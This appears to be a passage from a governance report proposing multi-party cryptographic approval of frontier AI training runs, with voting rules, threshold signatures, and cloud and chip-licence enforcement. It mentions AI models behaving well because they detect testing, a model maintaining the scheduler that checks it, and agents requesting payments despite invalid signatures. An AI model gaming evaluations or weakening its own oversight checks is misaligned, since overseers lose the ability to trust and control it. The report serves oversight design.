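The oldest argument for adding voters is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each approver recognises an unsafe run 80% of the time, a majority of three does so 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%.

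Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reject the second conclusion, that a large enough crowd is infallible, because real voters "notoriously" violate the independence premise. With more defensible premises, they find that large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. The slides for *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* define independence more carefully, requiring votes to be independent only once everything that influences several voters at once is held fixed, including shared evidence and the difficulty of the case.

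Adding approvers helps much less when some unsafe runs are hard for all of them to detect. Assume that a quarter of unsafe runs are well disguised, and that each approver passes 65% of those but only 5% of the others. Each approver passes 20% of unsafe runs overall, as before, but a 3-of-5 rule passes 19% of them instead of 5.8%, hardly better than a single approver. Unanimity passes 2.9% instead of 0.03%. A majority vote is more likely than a single approver to pass a disguised run, because each approver is more likely than not to be fooled by it.

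This example only requires the approvers to find the same cases hard, even if they never talk to each other and have no interest in common. One such case could be a model that performs well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, since more approvers running similar tests would get the same misleading result.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also see a tension between independence and competence. For example, if all five approvers read METR's findings, each would be better informed, but a mistake in the findings could mislead all of them. As a practical compromise, each approver could record a preliminary view based on its own checks before seeing the others' work.

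### Whether extra checks make people careless

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards might make the sites less secure.

Part of his argument is that each new component can introduce a fault that wrecks the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Each added approver could likewise let a developer's secrets leak. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the risk of a leak is 4.9% with five approvers and 8.6% with nine, whatever the voting threshold.

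Sagan also expected people to take less care when they know that others are checking, which he called social shirking. He gives the Minot incident as an example in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design writer Don Norman describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed but which still crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. *Redundancy and Reliability* formally models checkers who weigh their own effort against the penalty for a shared failure, and finds that each one becomes more likely to miss an error as the team grows.

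Finally, safeguards can encourage people to take bigger risks. NASA knew before the 1986 Challenger disaster that the O-rings sealing the space shuttle's booster rockets were a problem, but Downer reports that its engineers remained confident because every O-ring had a backup. A laboratory might similarly propose a riskier training run because it expects five outside bodies to catch any mistake.

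In a reply titled *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was useless. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and the force performed much better and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's performance rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. No public data showed which curve was right, but Bunn doubted that sites around the world would employ so many guards if the collapse were real. More guards can also make insiders less dangerous, because a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule.

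Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated all three effects. Shared failures made the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient. Overconfidence did no direct damage but left the system more exposed to a shared failure. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, it is only weak evidence about real guards.

Bunn's argument is the stronger one for approvers. Shirking would have to raise each member's error rate from 20% to about 33% before a 3-of-5 committee passed as many unsafe runs as one careful approver. That could happen if approvers merely skimmed each other's reports, but it is a large effect to assume without data. Bunn proposed measuring guards' performance in mock attacks. Similarly, an independent office could occasionally send approvers an application with a planted flaw and record who found it. This would also give them a reason to stay alert.

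### Mandatory seats

An approver has a mandatory seat if its agreement is always needed. Britain and the United States each had one for the Thor missiles. In the five-approver scheme, the auditor might have one, and approval would then require the auditor and any two others.

Under the original 10% assumptions, giving one approver a veto cuts the risk of capture from 0.86% to 0.52%, but absences would then block 10.3% of runs. A plain 4-of-5 rule does better on both counts, with a 0.046% risk of capture and 8.1% of runs blocked. If all approvers are equally reliable, raising the threshold therefore makes more sense than giving one of them a veto. Giving a second approver a veto would increase the share of blocked runs to about 19%.

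A mandatory seat makes more sense if one approver is much more reliable than the rest. If the auditor had only a 1% chance of capture and a 1% chance of absence, making its seat mandatory would lower the risk of capture to about 0.05% and the risk of a blocked run to 1.4%. A mandatory seat might also suit an approver that alone can judge something essential, such as whether the model's weights are safe from theft, because the others might not know enough to justify overriding its refusal.

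*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes a comparable rule in its scheme for controlling AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent contribute to a fund for or against it, and the balance determines how much computing power the agent receives. But no amount of support can authorise an agent that fails a separately certified safety condition.

The developer's safety committee is a good candidate for a mandatory seat, as long as its vote doesn't count towards the threshold. Training would then require approval from the committee and three of the four outsiders. This would prevent executives from using outside approvals to overrule their own safety staff, and the committee's approval could not replace an outsider's.

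### Starting and stopping

A rule can require several votes to start a run and only one to pause it. The argument for this is that a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a mistaken start. Engineers can usually resume a paused run from its last checkpoint, though they lose some time and money. A finished model may already have been copied or been used to help build another. Under the Minuteman procedure, by contrast, a single crew cannot stop an authorised launch.

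If a run becomes dangerous halfway through and each of five approvers, judging independently, has a 60% chance of noticing, the chance of a pause is 99% when any one of them can pause the run and 68% when three must agree. Letting a single approver pause a run also causes more false alarms. If each approver would wrongly pause 5% of safe runs, a single-vote rule would interrupt 23% of them, compared with about 0.1% under a three-vote rule.

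Interrupting nearly a quarter of safe runs is tolerable only if the pauses are short. For example, one approver might stop a run for 72 hours, after which it could resume only if as many approvers voted for it as were needed to start it. Each pause should require new written evidence, so that one approver could not renew it indefinitely on the same grounds. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms works on a similar principle.

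Chandra and colleagues also require a larger margin of support to start an agent than to keep it running. When support falls between the two levels, the agent stays as it is, running or stopped, so small changes in opinion don't repeatedly switch it on and off. But because their scheme measures net support, one objector cannot necessarily halt an agent. They also exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from its scope. Such harm is the main worry in successor training, so letting a single vote pause training is safer.

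The pause must cover saved checkpoints as well as the training run. Otherwise the company could stop training and still use the unfinished model to develop its successor.

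## Splitting a key among the approvers

After the approvers vote, someone must be able to check that enough of them said yes. Emails and scanned letters are easy to forge, and a company in a hurry could misreport a vote. Digital signatures are much harder to fake. A signer has a private key, which is a large secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to sign a document, which here would be the approval record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact document.

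The approvers could split one private key among themselves so that none can sign alone. Alternatively, each could keep its own key, and the checker could count the signatures.

### Sharing a secret

Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that at least a set number of them are needed to rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

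A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so every number lies between 0 and 16. A dealer wants to share the secret 11 among three approvers so that any two can rebuild it. The dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 5, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* (mod 17).

The secret is the value at *x* = 0, and each approver gets the value at another point:

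- approver 1 gets 11 + 5 = 16;
- approver 2 gets 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4;
- approver 3 gets 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9.

Suppose approvers 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. The line changes by 9 − 16 = −7 between their points, and −7 is the same as 10 modulo 17. The points are two steps apart, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is one step back from approver 1's share, at 16 − 5 = 11.

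Software does the same thing by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight for approver *i* is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over every other approver *j* who takes part. For approvers 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9 (because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17), so the weights become 10 and 8. The weighted sum is 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11.

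Approver 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from the number 16. A secret of 0 with a slope of 16 would produce that share, as would a secret of 3 with a slope of 13, and each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so every secret remains as likely as it was before. A faster computer would not help approver 1, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

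For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer would use a curve with an *x*² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. Real systems replace 17 with a much larger prime, often about 76 digits long.

The basic method doesn't detect a false share. If approver 3 handed over 10 instead of 9, the two approvers would rebuild the key as 2 and have no warning of the error. Verifiable secret sharing fixes this by publishing extra values that each holder can use to test a share.

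### When one machine holds the key

Suppose three approvers bring their shares to a computer and rebuild the key to approve Cedar-3, the invented model in the earlier approval record. That computer briefly holds the whole key. Malicious software or a dishonest operator could copy it, then sign approvals for Cedar-4 and every later model without asking anyone. The approvers would have no reliable way to find out that a copy existed. The dealer who created the key could also have kept a copy.

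A threshold signature avoids this, because the approvers sign together without putting their shares in one place. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the general idea as several parties carrying out a cryptographic operation without combining the private key anywhere. The operation stays secure as long as an attacker controls fewer than a set number of the parties. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) lists Fireblocks and BitGo among the companies that already protect digital currency this way.

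### FROST step by step

FROST is a well-documented threshold signature scheme, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify in enough detail for programmers to build. It divides up a common type of signature called a Schnorr signature. A single Schnorr signer with private key *s* picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, for one use only, and calculates

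*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*.

The number *c*, called the challenge, is a hash of the document, the public key and a commitment to *r*. The commitment is a public value that fixes *r* without revealing it. The signature consists of the commitment and *z*. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, several approvers can each calculate part of it.

The approvers first need shares of a key that nobody has seen. The FROST specification covers this step only in an appendix on using a trusted dealer, but FROST also works with distributed key generation, in which every approver acts as a dealer for part of the key. In the small example, the three approvers might secretly draw the lines 3 + 9*x*, 6 + *x* and 2 + 12*x*. Each approver sends the other two different points on its line. Approver 1 calculates 12 from its own line, receives 7 and 14, and adds all three to get 33, which is 16 modulo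 17. That is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to 11 + 5*x* modulo 17. This time no dealer knows the secret is 11. The approvers also publish commitments, from which anyone can calculate the group's public key.

Signing takes two rounds. A coordinator, who passes messages but holds no share of the key, chooses which approvers will take part. In the first round, each chosen approver creates two nonces and sends the coordinator a commitment to each nonce.

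In the second round the coordinator sends everyone the document and the full list of commitments. Each approver should now check that this is the record it reviewed. It then hashes the document, the public key and the list to get a "binding factor", which it uses to mix its two nonces into one. The mixing protects against a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes, in which an attacker combined pieces from several signing sessions. Finally, the approver sends back

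*z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c* × *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is its mixed nonce, *w*ᵢ is its weight from the secret-sharing formula and *s*ᵢ is its share.

The coordinator adds up these answers. Say the challenge is 4 and the mixed nonces of approvers 1 and 3 are 5 and 7. Approver 1 calculates 5 + 4 × 10 × 16 = 645, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. Approver 3 calculates 7 + 4 × 8 × 9 = 295, which leaves 6. Their total is 22, which leaves 5. A single signer with the key 11 and the nonce 12 would have calculated 12 + 4 × 11 = 56, which also leaves 5. The result is one ordinary signature, although nobody assembled the key. With the right settings, software that already checks Ed25519 signatures, a widely used type, will accept it unchanged.

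A dishonest coordinator could delay a signature but not forge one. An approver that drops out between rounds also causes delay, since the others must start again without it.

If an approver used the same two nonces for three different records, anyone who saw all three answers could work out the approver's share of the key with a little algebra. Connolly and colleagues therefore mix 32 bytes of fresh randomness into every nonce, which makes an accidental repeat extremely unlikely. An approver could still reuse nonces by restoring its signing computer from a backup made between the two rounds.

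### A list of separate signatures

In the simpler arrangement, each approver has its own ordinary key. The approvers sign the same record separately, and the checker counts the valid signatures.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that have halted and may not restart themselves. The software records the evidence, a person adds a decision and reasons, and at least *k* of *n* registered people sign both parts. A second signature from the same person doesn't count. Each record also has a unique number, so nobody can reuse an old approval for a new event. In a test with a threshold of two, an attacker with one stolen key failed in all 2,000 attempts. That result follows from the counting rule, so the test mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly.

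A list shows who approved, whereas a threshold signature hides this. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) treats the concealment as an advantage, because people can then prove they helped train a model without revealing their names. An approver that fears retaliation might also want anonymity. But if a training run ended badly, courts and the public would want to know whether the auditor had approved it or only parties friendly to the company had. The approvers could keep signed minutes alongside the threshold signature, but that would recreate the list.

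A third option is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a whole key and signs only after enough approvers authorise it. Porechna warns that anyone who breaks into the device can bypass the approvers, and cites practical attacks on such devices.

| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | Shows who approved | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that rebuild a key | On one machine while signing | No | One public key |
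| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the approvers generated the key together | No | One public key |
| Hardware security module | Inside the device | Only in the device's records | One public key |
| Separate signatures | No shared key exists | Yes | All the public keys and the counting rule |

Separate signatures are probably the best choice for approving training. There would be only a handful of approvers and a few major votes per model, so checking five signatures instead of one would take almost no extra work. Separate signatures also make mandatory seats easy to enforce, because the checker only has to look for the auditor's signature. A threshold signature is worth the extra complexity when the checker can accept only one signature, as might be true of some hardware.

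### Refreshing shares and replacing an approver

A thief who steals one share this year and another next year could eventually collect enough to sign. Share refresh prevents this by changing all the shares without changing the secret. The approvers jointly generate a random line that passes through the origin, and each adds the height of its point on that line to its share.

If that line is 3*x*, the shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1. They now lie on 11 + 8*x*, so any two still give 11. A thief with approver 1's old share and approver 3's new one would calculate 15 instead. The public key stays the same, so nobody who checks signatures has to change anything. But refreshing doesn't stop a thief who already has two old shares, and it works only if the approvers delete the old ones.

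To replace an approver, enough of the existing approvers can issue a fresh set of shares to the new group, again without changing the public key or rebuilding the secret. The departing approver's old share will not combine with the new ones. But if three former approvers in a 3-of-5 scheme all kept their old shares, they could still sign with them. When several approvers leave at about the same time, it would be safer to create a new key and withdraw the old one.

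A list takes less work to update, since an administrator deletes one public key and adds another. But whoever controls the list could add keys until they had enough votes. Fernandez therefore requires a signed approval for any change to the register of signers. He also keeps a removed signer's earlier approvals valid while rejecting later ones, so replacing an auditor would not cast doubt on past decisions.

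### Standards and quantum computers

Threshold signatures are mature enough to use, but official standards for them lag behind. The FROST specification is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards many governments and companies follow, lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from August 2022.

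In January 2026 NIST invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public study. By October, teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals, including FROST, according to NIST's list. NIST originally wanted complete submissions, with working code, by October 19, but in November its page still gave no confirmed deadline. Brandão and Peralta expect a first report around 2027. It will compare the schemes and may recommend further work, so an official standard is probably some years away.

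A large enough quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr private key from the public key, even if the private key had been split using FROST. NIST plans to stop allowing signatures with this weakness by 2035, though it may still permit them in combination with a resistant scheme. It has standardised two resistant replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but the standards cover only a single signer.

Splitting a key among several signers is harder with the quantum-resistant replacements. Three of the 60 proposals, named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, do it for ML-DSA. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that shares of the starting secret don't turn into shares of the signature. General methods for computing on shared secrets could get around this in principle, but they may be far too slow. Porechna found no complete method for SLH-DSA that works without a trusted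 dealer. More replacements may follow, since NIST moved nine other quantum-resistant schemes into a third round of evaluation in 2026, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*.

Moving to quantum-resistant signatures will be easier with separate signatures, which is another reason to prefer them. Each approver can switch to ML-DSA when it is ready without disturbing the others, whereas a group with a threshold key would have to generate new shares and adopt a new signing protocol. The threat from quantum computers is less urgent for an approval that expires within months than for a public key built into chips that will run for a decade.

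### Key ceremonies for the internet's address book

The longest-running public example of shared control over a key comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that an answer is genuine, and all of them ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, has used the key in public ceremonies since 2010, usually four times a year. Staff follow a detailed script, broadcast the event and publish the records.

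ICANN keeps copies of the key in hardware security modules at two American sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must take part to activate a module. Each officer keeps the key to a deposit box that contains a smart card. The boxes are inside ICANN's safe, so neither the staff nor the officers can activate a module alone. In the original design, seven other volunteers held cards for recovering a backup, and five of the seven were needed.

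In February 2020 a lock on one of the California safes failed the day before a ceremony. Three officers were willing to take part, but staff could not reach their cards, which were all in that safe. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony took place four days late. Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures were for the following quarter.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. The officers could not travel, so several posted their box keys to ICANN and watched by video while staff carried out the ceremony. The staff produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, to avoid another meeting soon. ICANN handled this openly, and nothing suggests that anyone misused the keys. But on that day its staff physically held everything they needed to sign, and only the people watching could have objected. Approvers of AI training should agree on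 emergency procedures in advance, or they may end up lending their keys to the developer.

### A lost key share

Even cryptographers can lose keys, as happened in the autumn 2025 election of officers and directors at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). The online voting system encrypted every ballot, and three trustees each held a share of the decryption key. The association required all three to take part in decrypting the result so that two trustees could not collude to read individual votes.

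After voting closed, one trustee turned out to have lost his private key irretrievably. Nobody could count the ballots without it, so the association reran the election. It called the loss an honest mistake, replaced the trustee and changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees.

The rerun took about a month and caused some embarrassment. Losing a key would do more harm to training approvers if they had built a single shared public key into equipment they could not easily update. Each approver could keep a backup of its share in another building, though this would give a thief another copy to steal. The approvers could also sign a harmless test record every month to discover a missing share while enough others remained to issue new ones.

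### Valid signatures on the wrong record

Cryptography can prove that enough keys signed a particular record, but not that the signers understood it, that they signed it freely, or that it is true. An approver who signs under threat produces the same signature as a willing one. Two of the largest thefts of digital currency happened without anyone breaking the cryptography.

Ronin was a bridge for moving digital currency in and out of a popular online game. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, but the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. In November 2021 a community organisation that ran another validator let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a rush of new users. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis, obtained all five signatures and took about $620 million, which nobody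 noticed for six days.

The earlier figure of 0.09% for a 5-of-9 rule assumed that the signers fail independently, but at Ronin breaking into one company was enough to obtain the required signatures. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally measure an approval rule by the smallest group of signers that could authorise a false claim, and note that the measure fails if signers share credentials. Two approvers that used the same security contractor, or kept their keys with the same cloud provider, could repeat Ronin's mistake even if neither lent anyone a key. An auditor should therefore check where each key is kept and who can use it, as well as whose name is on it.

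In February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, although its signers held separate keys. The attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer from a well-protected account, but the signers' devices received an instruction that handed over control of the account. The devices displayed this instruction in a form that people could not easily read, and several signers, including the chief executive, approved it with valid signatures.

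The signers all relied on the same page, so a single fault there defeated all of them. An approval record would be longer and more technical than a bank transfer, and its fingerprint is a string of characters that people can't interpret. If all five approvers opened the record on the developer's website, anyone who altered the page could trick them all into signing a higher compute ceiling. Each approver should instead get the files itself, calculate the fingerprint with its own software, and compare it with the one on its signing device. The device should also show the main terms in plain words, such as the model's name, the ceiling and the expiry date.

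Even careful reading will not reveal that a record is false. Zhu and colleagues tested AI agents that could request protected actions, such as payments, which a software gate would carry out only with valid signatures. When the signatures were invalid, two models still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, and the gate blocked every request. In a separate test with one model, a false claim could pass the gate when enough compromised signers had endorsed it. Even honest signers of an approval record might endorse a falsehood if the developer had given them all the same doctored logs of its computer use.

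## Making the decision binding on computers

Even an accurate, properly signed approval record has no effect on a data centre by itself. To start a training run, an engineer submits a job to a scheduler, the program that allocates a company's chips. The scheduler checks the engineer's permissions and loads the training code onto thousands of chips. Unless one of these steps requires the approvers' signatures, the job will start even if they rejected it or never considered it.

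The strength of any such check depends on who can remove it. A company's administrators can rewrite the company's own software, but they cannot easily rewrite a cloud provider's, and nobody can redesign a circuit after the chip leaves the factory.

### Checks inside the company

The easiest method is to change the scheduler so that, before starting a large job, it calculates the fingerprint of the training code, compares it with the approval record and counts the valid signatures. Two employees would then have to confirm the launch. This would catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer submitting a version of the code that the approvers never saw.

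The company's executives could order an administrator to switch the check off. Where AI writes most of the code, the existing model might also maintain the scheduler, so people would have to review every change to the check. The company could record each launch and each change to the rules in a log that it cannot edit but its embedded evaluators can read. Its executives could still bypass the check, but the evaluators could find out within hours.

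### Locking up the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and nobody can run the model without them. A company could encrypt a new model's weights and split the key among the approvers, so that any three of the five together could decrypt them. This would suit the last of the three votes proposed earlier, on whether a finished model may work on its successors.

Locking the weights with encryption would do little to enforce the vote before pretraining. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so the company needs no locked file to begin. The existing model, Cedar-2 in the earlier example, is already answering customers, and the approvers could not lock its weights without shutting down the product. The company's chips also produce the new weights, so the approvers would have to trust that nobody had saved a copy before the encryption.

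RAND, an American research organisation, rates how well companies protect model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that a company at SL3 could probably thwart criminal gangs and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand attacks by states. No company had reached SL3 by September 2024. Security has probably improved since, but the scale measures how well a company protects weights that it wants to protect, and joint control also has to work when the company's own leaders try to get at them.

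Hardware could reduce the approvers' need to trust the company's account of how many copies of the weights exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that encrypt weights before they leave the chip, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them.

### Cloud providers

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider cannot start a training run if the provider refuses the job. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that providers could cap a customer's total computation and make large-scale access depend on conditions, such as handing over audit results. Regulators would set the conditions and providers would enforce them, because a provider that decided who qualifies would earn more by approving customers. Under a joint approval rule, the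 provider would only have to count valid signatures.

Providers could do this without reading the customer's code. Suppose Cedar-3's developer rents 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Pretraining with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 58 days, or 139 million chip-hours, and providers already count chip-hours for billing. A provider could warn the approvers at 80% of that figure and stop the job at 100%. The conversion is approximate. If the developer's engineers got 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip, the same chip-hours would provide 25% more computation than the approvers had allowed.

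Cloud providers already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of control as deployable now. It also notes that customers can move to a country with looser rules and that the control does not cover chips a company owns. Google both rents out chips and trains its own models, so it would be enforcing the decision on itself.

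A customer could also spread a training run across several providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that used 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to pool their records to catch this. They could also look for the patterns of power and network use that training produces. Classifiers have recognised AI training from these patterns with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their jobs.

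### Three proposals for a shared start switch

Sastry and colleagues also describe a scheme very close to a joint approval rule. Several parties would share control over a "start switch" for risky training runs by casting digital votes and vetoes. Modified chips and software would begin processing a workload only once all the parties had cryptographically signed it. Within one country, the parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The same mechanism could cover the largest jobs that run a finished model, which would matter if thousands of copies of that model were doing research.

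The paper presents this as a speculative idea that may be justified only in extreme scenarios, and its 19 authors disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable. They note that shared control could restrain a lone actor but would give great power to every party with a veto. The voters would also need sensitive details of the training run. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a run stays under its compute limit without disclosing the model's size.

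Belfield, one of those 19 authors, proposes the idea as part of a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would first register each chip, then audit who holds it, and later require safety features inside it. One such feature is multiparty control, which would let chips start a frontier run only after all the parties had approved it. He compares this to "distributing a veto". His main purpose is to make smuggled chips useless, since a smuggler could not get the approvals. The treaty would also give manufacturers a reason to build in this control, because the member countries could require it in every advanced chip they produce.

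Both versions require every party's signature, so they would share unanimity's high risk of blocked training runs. The cryptography doesn't require unanimity, since a chip can check for three signatures as easily as for five.

In Petrie and colleagues' design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor could block very large training runs that lack a licence, or require a signature for one specific run. The design leaves open how many signatures a licence needs; it might require them from all of a set of governments or from a majority. The majority version is a *k*-of-*n* threshold with governments as the approvers, and the same circuits could also count an auditor's signature.

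They also describe a voluntary route, in which a company could commit its own devices to a set of rules for a fixed period. The company could not undo the commitment, and others could verify it. Two rival laboratories might each bind their chips to a joint approval rule if the other did the same, which would partly answer Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaint that neither can slow down alone.

### One licence from request to expiry

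James Petrie has published two more detailed designs of his own. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), he proposes putting the check in firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. His example licence allows one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, and he suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, might have to sign it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he proposes building the check into the chip's circuits instead.

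Applied to Cedar-3 and the five approvers, with features of both designs, one licence would work like this:

1. A chip powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number, and the developer sends this to the approvers with the chip's identity number and the fingerprint of the approval record.
2. Each approver's signing computer checks that the approver voted for this record, that the record has not expired, and that the licences issued so far stay within the compute ceiling. It then signs a licence for that chip, that random number and 10¹⁵ cycles.
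3. The chip, which has the approvers' public keys built in, confirms that three different approvers signed and that the random number is the one it has just generated. An old licence fails this test, as does a licence for another chip.
4. The chip adds 10¹⁵ to its allowance and starts work, subtracting one for each cycle. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the allowance lasts just under a week.
5. The developer requests the next licence before the allowance runs out. If fewer than three approvers sign, the count reaches zero and the chip stops.

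The run would need about nine licences for each chip, or 900,000 in all. People cannot review that many, so they would vote once on the record and software would sign the licences. Anyone who took over three of the signing computers could then license a run that no person had approved.

The licence expires because a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop. If the chip needs a new licence every week, blocking messages would not keep it running.

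How long each licence should last is another version of the always/never dilemma. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. But a week is too long if one approver can pause a run for 72 hours, as in the earlier scheme, because a newly licensed chip would still be running when the pause ended. Daily licences would be better, and the developer's scheduler should also stop the run as soon as a pause is called. The signing computers would all have to enforce the pause too, since the other four approvers could otherwise keep issuing valid licences.

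In the 2025 design, thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip each need their own licence. Each block performs a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its licensed allowance runs out. To run the chip without licences, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit once designers add protection against physical attacks.

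A licence works much like the code for a PAL, the lock on a nuclear weapon. A PAL code must be kept secret because anyone who learns it can use it, but a licence need not be secret because it works only once and on one chip. One person can hold a PAL code, although Sastry and colleagues cite PALs as a precedent and describe them as needing several authorised people. Whatever the lock, the requirement that several parties approve has to come from the rule about signatures.

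The lock on a chip also has to withstand more than a PAL, which has to delay a thief or a disloyal unit until someone can respond. An AI company would legally own the licensed chips and keep them for years in its own building, where skilled engineers would have plenty of time to study them.

### How close the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated the readiness of each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" means that engineers need no fundamental research to build the mechanism. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear path to being built.

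| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers refusing access | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control of training runs | Speculative |

Multiparty control is the only one of the 20 that he places wholly in the lowest category. He found no prototype and lists open questions about how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

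The rating comes from one researcher's reading of the literature, not from trying to build anything, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some of the open questions also look answerable. Separate signatures make keys easier to manage, and a 3-of-5 rule still works if two signatories don't respond. Checking signatures takes far less than a second, a negligible delay in a 58-day run, though the approvers' deliberations would take longer. Choosing the signatories is a political problem that a prototype won't settle. The real engineering obstacles are the metering and the off-switch, which Ansari rates one step higher.

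Even so, the hardware will not arrive soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, licensed chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. That looks very late given METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

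Firmware could be quicker. In 2024 Petrie thought a firmware licence could be ready within a year, partly because Nvidia's documentation suggested the H100 already had the necessary security features. In 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licences as requiring R&D. Petrie may still have been right about the engineering, since his estimate assumed that a chip company would do the work. Even Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, who want licences and compute caps as part of a global "pause button", concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not ready to deploy.

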